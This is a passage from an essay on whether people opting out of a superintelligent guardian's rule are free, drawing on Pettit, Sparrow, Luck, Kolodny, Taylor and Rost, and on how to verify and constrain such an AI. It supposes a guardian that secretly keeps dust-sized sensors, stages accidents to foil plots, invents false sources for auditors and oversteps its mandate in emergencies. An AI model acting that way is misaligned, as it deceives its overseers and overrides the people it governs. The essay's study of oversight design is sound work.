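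A search that finds nothing is good evidence that there are no sensors only if it would probably have found them. Suppose the settlers think there is a 50% chance that the guardian left sensors behind. If their search would find 90% of such sensors and turns up nothing, the chance falls to about 9%. But if the sensors are the size of dust and the search would find only 1% of them, the chance falls only to 49.7%. Searching again with the same equipment hardly helps, because it will miss the same sensors.

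The settlers could instead watch for radio signals at the edge of the settlement, since a sensor is no use to the guardian unless its recordings get out. But they would miss a sensor that stored a year of recordings and was then carried out by a bird.

Mathematical proof is another partial answer. Sandberg's point about undecidable threats rules out a test that works for every program and for all time, but Nayebi proves that a checker can test whether an AI will break its rules within a fixed number of steps. The test can take the form of a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces the checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The guardian could use one to show that its program won't spy on the settlement within that number of steps, while keeping the program secret. But the proof applies only to the program used in it and to the surroundings as described. It can't show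 that the same program is running in the valley, or that the guardian has no other copies.

The settlers could also set a trap by meeting in a kitchen and pretending to plan to blow up a bridge. If the guardian's robots are waiting at the bridge, it has been listening. A patient guardian would ignore the trap, but it would then have to ignore real plots too or risk exposing itself, which makes spying less useful. It might still stop a real plot by faking an accident, such as a flat tyre on the plotters' van.

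Auditors could look for this by picking, for example, a thousand of the guardian's decisions that affected the settlement and requiring it to show what outside observation each was based on. The guardian could invent false sources, but it would have to make them all consistent with one another and with records it didn't control.

People have a similar problem with governments, since nobody can prove that the state isn't tapping their phone. But governments employ people, who sometimes reveal secrets. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave journalists documents that revealed secret mass surveillance. A guardian that ran everything itself would have no human workers who could expose it. If its builders required human staff to handle its records, including some chosen by the settlers, it would have to hide any spying from them.

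The most promising approach is to make the guardian easy to detect from the beginning. Its builders could require every sensor to be large and to emit a signal that a cheap receiver can pick up. Inspectors would check the factories for other kinds of sensor, which is easier than searching a valley for sensors the size of dust. This has to happen while humans can still understand what the factories make. Once a guardian can build undetectable sensors in secret, it may be unable to prove that it has left, even if it has.

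The settlers could therefore have good reason to believe that nobody was watching them, but probably not proof. Some might accept this, while others might prefer a guardian with weaker sensors, even if it protected them less well from outsiders.

Opting back in needs safeguards too. A message from a settler's phone saying "I want to come back" could come from the guardian, so she should tell the office that took her refusal, in person if she can. She should also be able to resume the guardian's services one at a time. If she breaks a hip and wants hospital care again, the office can restore her medical care without allowing sensors in her kitchen.

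## Whether people who may leave only by permission are free

Suppose the guardian keeps its word. It removes its sensors from the settlement, deletes its records and leaves, and it does not interfere with the settlers for thirty years. It could still return whenever it chose, and they could not stop it. On one view of freedom, the settlers are free because nobody is interfering with them. On another, they are not free because they still have a master, even though it treats them considerately.

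### Pettit on the considerate master

The philosopher Philip Pettit has done most to revive the idea that a person with a considerate master is still unfree, which he traces to ancient Rome. A Roman slave whose owner let him do as he liked still acted by the owner's permission, and the Romans didn't call him free. Pettit calls the slave's condition *domination* and thinks of freedom as its absence. In his 1997 definition, one agent dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make.

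The definition depends on a capacity to interfere, so the interference need never happen. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking about politics but lets her speak at election time. She can say what she likes only because he doesn't mind. For Pettit, interference includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, misleading someone about it, or credibly threatening any of these. A hidden sensor in a kitchen would probably count as interference, because the family would think they were talking in private.

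"Arbitrary" power here means power that the people subject to it don't control, even if it is used reasonably. Robert Taylor (2017), in *Exit Left*, retells Pettit's example of a man who gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard and tells her to return it only at 24 hours' notice. If he begs for it that evening and she refuses, she is following his own instructions, so she doesn't dominate him. Likewise, the guardian wouldn't dominate a settler by holding her to a year's waiting period that she had asked it to enforce. Citizens rarely give governments such exact instructions, so for governments Pettit relies on *contestation*. People must be able to challenge a decision that ignores their interests, as they see them, and have a real chance of getting it changed.

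Pettit thinks a person can be free even if others have some power over her. He cares most about whether she is secure in her basic liberties. These are the choices that are important for living well in her society and that everyone can enjoy at the same time, such as speaking, moving house and managing her own affairs. He thinks people are secure enough when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

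### Sparrow's case against a friendly superintelligence

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if computers ever got control, we would survive only as long as they let us, and that if we were lucky they might keep us as pets. Many people who worry about superintelligence have since worked on ensuring that it would treat us well. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even if they succeed, the result would be a disaster for freedom, because even a well-treated pet runs and plays only because its owner allows it.

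Sparrow considers the objection that a friendly AI would interfere only in our interests. He answers that a dictator who did the same would still be a dictator, and people's freedom would disappear as soon as he changed his mind. The AI might also ask people what they wanted and listen to their discussions. Sparrow thinks this point has some merit, but that people need more than to be heard by their rulers to be free. Something must also stop the rulers from going ahead if they fail to convince the people, and the ultimate check is the people's capacity to overthrow them. Most writers on superintelligence assume that it could defeat any attempt to overthrow it.

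Another objection is that builders could make an AI that never wanted to harm us. Sparrow replies that it could still harm us if it wanted to, so our safety would depend entirely on its wants. People would be free only if the AI *could not* act against their interests, presumably because its design prevented it from ever wanting to. He doubts that anyone could limit a superintelligence this way, and he isn't sure that something so limited would count as an agent. Fixed motives would also be dangerous, since the AI might be permanently wrong about people's interests.

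He expects domination to affect how people behave. Dogs and cats work to please the people who feed them, and humans might similarly pander to an AI. They might also find it hard to make plans while wondering how it would react. This is plausible for people who deal with the guardian every day. Settlers who hadn't heard from it for thirty years might hardly think about it, but Pettit holds that people can be dominated without being aware of it.

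Sparrow concludes that if superintelligence is a real prospect, we should reconsider whether to research AI at all. He doesn't discuss letting people leave, and his standard would be very hard for the settlers to meet. They would be free only if they could defeat the guardian, which would take weapons that can defeat a superintelligence. Such weapons would put everybody else at the settlers' mercy, and the guardian bans a short list of machines to stop small groups from having anything so destructive.

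### Luck's comparison with God

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, tests Sparrow's argument by replacing the AI with God. Sparrow argues that we should want to be free, so we should not want anything to dominate us, and therefore should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist. But an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God could also interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow such a God or look God in the eye as an equal. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that there is no God, not even one who never intervenes.

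The comparison also weakens Sparrow's doubt about whether an AI with fixed motives could be an agent. A perfectly good God cannot want to do evil, and people don't usually conclude that God isn't an agent. Luck adds that he hopes his readers are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents.

Luck avoids the conclusion about God by giving up the premise that we should want to be as free as possible. He imagines a future in which luxury has corrupted humanity, and people decide to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten their comfort. If their AI can never act against human interests, they destroy or dominate all other sentient life, but an AI that can do so stops them. Luck thinks the future with the second AI is clearly better, even though that AI dominates humanity. He recommends "optimal" freedom, which is as much freedom as people can have alongside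 a power that would interfere only when that was right. He compares this to Anca Gheaus's view that parents should keep some uncontrolled power over their children, because the children would lose good care and intimacy without it.

Luck's example of a war in space involves harm to others. Like Bostrom's argument, it therefore supports giving an AI the power to stop mass killing, but not the power to decide what medicine a settler takes. An AI with no other power could prevent the war just as well. The comparison with parents is also limited, as Luck accepts, because it may be permissible to dominate children for their own good but wrong to do the same to adults.

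The comparison with God also leaves out the settlers' main worry. Luck's God is perfectly good by definition, whereas the settlers would have to take the guardian's goodness on trust. Luck is not particularly confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of dominator, and claims only that if it were, the loss of freedom would not make its existence bad. Sparrow argues that people would be giving up their freedom, but shares Luck's view that this might sometimes be worth it, allowing that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets. The two are therefore closer than their titles suggest.

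### Whether an unused power matters

Other critics doubt that a power nobody uses can make people unfree. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer defend "negative" liberty, roughly the absence of interference. According to *Counter-Control & Republican Democracy*, they argue that negative liberty can already explain what is wrong with having a master, because a person is unfree whenever some option, or some set of options, is closed to her. A settler who can keep out the guardian's sensors or insult it in public, but not both, is less free than she looks, and we can say so without mentioning domination. Carter and Kramer would still disagree with Pettit about a guardian certain to leave her alone whatever she did, since it would close no options to her.

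The disagreement can affect which guardian people should prefer. Suppose one guardian has a 99.9% chance of staying friendly to the settlers for a century, but nothing would restrain it if it turned on them. A different guardian has only a 95% chance of staying friendly, but a rival would stop it nine times out of ten. The settlers' chance of being left alone is 99.9% under the unrestrained guardian and

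0.95 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 99.5%

under the restrained one. Someone who cares only about avoiding interference should choose the unrestrained guardian. In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Frank Lovett and Pettit hold that protections should make non-interference as probable as possible in each scenario where the other party has the power to interfere. This favours the restrained guardian, because if it turned hostile the settlers would have a 90% chance instead of none. Lovett and Pettit's rule costs the settlers 0.4 percentage points of safety in this example. But the comparison takes the 99.9% as given, and people who can't examine the guardian's motives have good reason not to.

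Niko Kolodny argued in *The Pecking Order* (2023) that Pettit's theory makes everybody unfree. If the mere possibility of interference is enough for domination, any group of neighbours who could overpower a man dominate him, even if they have never met each other. Pettit answers by distinguishing a power that somebody has from a power that somebody might come to have. The neighbours don't yet form an agent that knows it could overpower the man, so they only might come to dominate him. This reply works for ordinary neighbours but not for the settlers' guardian, which already exists and knows it could overpower them.

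Kolodny thinks people's real complaint about masters is that they make others their inferiors, and that only natural persons can do this. He says the state is other people "when the robes and badges are stripped away", so citizens may object to being the inferiors of its officials. There would be nobody behind a guardian that ran itself. On his theory, the settlers could not complain of being its inferiors, although he accepts that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable in other ways. The settlers could still complain about human overseers who could send it into the settlement. Kolodny also thinks a hierarchy is less objectionable when people can easily escape it, so an open gate would help even if somebody could close it.

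### Cheap exit as a check on power

Taylor accepts Pettit's account of freedom but thinks Pettit's followers rely too much on votes, courts and unions. He would put more effort into making it easier to leave. A woman who could get a divorce and support herself can talk back to a bullying husband without leaving him, because he knows she could go. Taylor says exit restrains power only if it is legal, people have the means to leave, and their leaving hurts the person with the power. His example is the Great Migration of African Americans out of the segregated South, which led some Southern cities and states to crack down on lynching and improve schooling to keep their cheap labour.

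The guardian doesn't meet the last of these conditions. It needs neither the settlers' taxes nor their work, so their threat to leave gives it no reason to treat anyone better. Their departure could also leave the people who stay worse off. Following the economist Albert Hirschman, Taylor argues that when leaving is moderately difficult, the most determined critics go and the others lose their best advocates. His remedy is to pay for poorer people to leave as well. He also repeats Kant's warning that a world state would be a "soulless despotism", and prefers many countries with free migration between them, but under a single guardian there would be no other protector to move to.

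East Germany shows that a government may lose little power when it lets people leave only with its permission. Between 1963 and 1989 its government let West Germany buy the freedom of about 33,000 people, at an established price of 4,500 marks for a separated family member and 96,000 for a political prisoner. These people gained a great deal by leaving, but the government chose who went, kept control of everyone else and got paid. In 1989 Hungary let East Germans cross its territory into Austria, a route the East German government could not close because it ran through another country. Taylor thinks the exodus that followed, together with the street protests, was crucial in bringing the regime down.

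Pettit has written that people who can set an arrangement aside at will have a kind of control over it, which he calls the power of exit. According to Taylor, though, Pettit rejects the idea that moving away can limit domination by states. The point about exit wouldn't cover the settlers anyway, because they can set their arrangement aside only when the guardian is willing. If the guardian can call them back, it has as much power over them after they leave as it had before.

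### What would make an exit irrevocable

Yudkowsky told the Extropians that nobody can outrun a superintelligence. Distance would still weaken the guardian's control if none of its machinery travelled with the settlers. If they lived 40 light years away, the guardian would see what they did 40 years late, and its response would take at least another 40 years to arrive. Most of the people it wanted to punish would be dead by then, so it could hardly control the settlers with threats, though it could still send something to kill their grandchildren. Only a complete separation, like the closed-off universe that Jim Fehlinger asked about, would remove that power.

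A rival guardian could do for the settlers what Hungary did for the East Germans. Suppose there are two guardians, each with a 10% chance of turning against the settlement in the next century, and either can protect it from the other. If the chances are independent, the chance that both turn against it is only 1%. If the guardians are near copies of each other, it could be close to 10%. The guardians could also dominate the settlers together without ever discussing it. Pettit imagines someone walking into a café full of hostile racists, who dominate him if they each know that the others would back them up. Two guardians would dominate the settlement in the same way if each knew that the other wouldn't mind losing it. If the guardians instead went to war with each other, everyone else could die.

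The builders might instead divide the powers of one guardian. One system could patrol the boundary, another could control the factories, and a human office could keep the register of refusals. All three would have to agree before anything entered the settlement. The patrol need not be very intelligent. Pettit contrasts groups that make their own plans with teams that carry out fixed plans, such as lifesavers who know what to do if a current takes a swimmer out to sea. The lifesavers would dominate people on the beach only if they had something close to unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. A patrol with one set response to each banned machine would have much less power over the settlers than a superintelligence that had promised to respond in the same way. This protection lasts only as long as none of the three can deceive or overpower the others.

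A binding design, in which the guardian cannot enter without the settlers' consent, comes closest to what Sparrow demands. But an opt-out that overseers can cancel still depends on their permission, and if nobody can change the design, the guardian might one day be unable to stop a laboratory from making a plague. A better rule would allow changes only if several independent bodies agreed, one of them chosen by the settlers. The settlers would then share control of the limit on the guardian, a little like the man who decided when his friend should return the key.

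### Rost's six tests of authority

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks whether human institutions could properly control a superintelligence. He imagines one with a limited job, such as watching for threats to humanity's survival. Its constitution lets human institutions suspend or replace it and requires them to renew its authority from time to time. He assumes it at least tries to do its job. He then applies six tests and calls a failure *structural* if it would persist no matter how such a system was built.

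| Test | What it asks | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens judge the reasons for its decisions? | Structural failure; needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can people make it justify itself and penalise it? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress, though this is open to dispute |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its power? | Structural failure; needs new theory |
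| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where smaller bodies can't? | Structural failure; better institutions might repair it |
| Resilience | Could society carry on if it failed? | Structural failure; better institutions might repair it |

The system fails on subsidiarity because its role would keep growing. Legislatures that saw how well it worked would give it more to do, and it would overstep its mandate in emergencies and get approval afterwards. Independent reviewers who enforced its limits might prevent this. Several AIs that checked one another might avoid the danger of relying on one.

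Rost doesn't think better institutions can repair the failures of legitimacy and non-domination. Better tools might reveal hidden reasoning, but they wouldn't help citizens judge reasoning that no human could follow. And the usual remedy for domination is to reform the institution that dominates, but here the domination comes from the gap in ability.

He also explains why adding more checks may not help. A central bank can be secretive and still be under control, because legislators can see whether inflation is on target and can replace its governor. Each check on a superintelligence depends on whether the overseers can tell how well it is doing, so if they can't, the checks fail together. The patrol, the factories and the human office could fail in the same way if the guardian could fool all of them.

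Rost considers the objection that an AI defined as far beyond human abilities was bound to fail democratic tests. He replies that the same tests give mixed results for central banks, courts and the European Commission. This shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, since an AI that people can't understand would always fail a test of whether they understand it. He also separates the failures that institutions could repair from the ones they couldn't, which is more informative than the total.

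The system he tests has no opt-out for individuals. An opt-out would help with legitimacy, because the settlers would need to know only whether the guardian had stayed out and kept to the list. They wouldn't need to follow its reasoning about the whole world. An opt-out would do little to reduce domination, since a guardian that kept to a narrow job could still be able to do more.

### Raz and Dahl on rule by those who know best

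Joseph Raz's "service conception" of authority is more favourable to a guardian. It holds that an authority is legitimate if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following its directives than by deciding for themselves, even if they don't understand its reasoning. Raz also thought that authority could vary from person to person, so an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs. A guardian could therefore have authority over engineered viruses and none over a settler's diet. But the settler's exemption depends on how well she judges her diet, and her refusal carries little weight in itself. Raz later added that on some matters it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide correctly, which is a better argument for the settlers.

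Rost calls the service conception the most promising route to legitimacy for an AI, but points out that people have to be able to judge the authority's record. A superintelligence might influence the figures people use to judge it, and nobody would know how the world would have gone without it. A settlement that had opted out could provide some evidence of this. Within a few years, 5,000 people living without the guardian's medicine would give some idea of how much good the medicine does, although volunteers may differ from everyone else. The settlement could not show whether the guardian was preventing a disaster that would otherwise happen once in a thousand years.

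The political scientist Robert Dahl wrote the best-known modern critique of *guardianship*, the idea that those who know best should rule. As Rost summarises it, Dahl thought it practically impossible to find rulers with enough knowledge and virtue. A superintelligence might have enough knowledge, which would answer part of the objection, but it could still care about the wrong things. Dahl also distinguished delegating decisions to an expert from giving up the final say. A patient who trusts her doctor can still walk out of the appointment. Rost cites a related point from the philosopher David Estlund, that being an expert doesn't make someone the boss. If the settlers can leave only when the guardian agrees, they don't have the final say, even if it usually agrees.

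### What each side would accept

A defender of non-interference would call the opt-out a success if the guardian stayed out of whatever the settlers had refused, didn't punish them for refusing, and was very likely to go on behaving this way. She wouldn't care that the guardian had given permission. She would want good evidence that it wasn't watching, which the audits and detectable sensors in the earlier proposals might provide.

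A defender of non-domination would also ask what would happen if the guardian changed its mind. She would accept the opt-out only if somebody else could stop the guardian from returning and the settlers had an effective way to call on that protection. As Luck notes, Pettit thinks non-domination comes in degrees, so the defender could count a rival guardian, or a rule requiring the settlers' consent to any change, as progress even if neither was perfectly reliable.

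She wouldn't ask the guardian to lift its ban on engineered plagues. People could not all enjoy the liberty to make plagues at once, so a guardian whose only power over people was to stop them from doing it would not dominate anyone. Under such a guardian, she might see no need to leave. By her standard, a settler living next door to this guardian would be freer than a colonist at Alpha Centauri whose ship the Sysop could take over.

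Nobody yet knows how to confine a superintelligence that tightly. If a guardian can defeat everybody else combined, no promise it makes about the settlement will satisfy her, even one it keeps forever. She would have to get what she wants before anyone switches the guardian on, while people can still decide how much power it will have and who else will have power.
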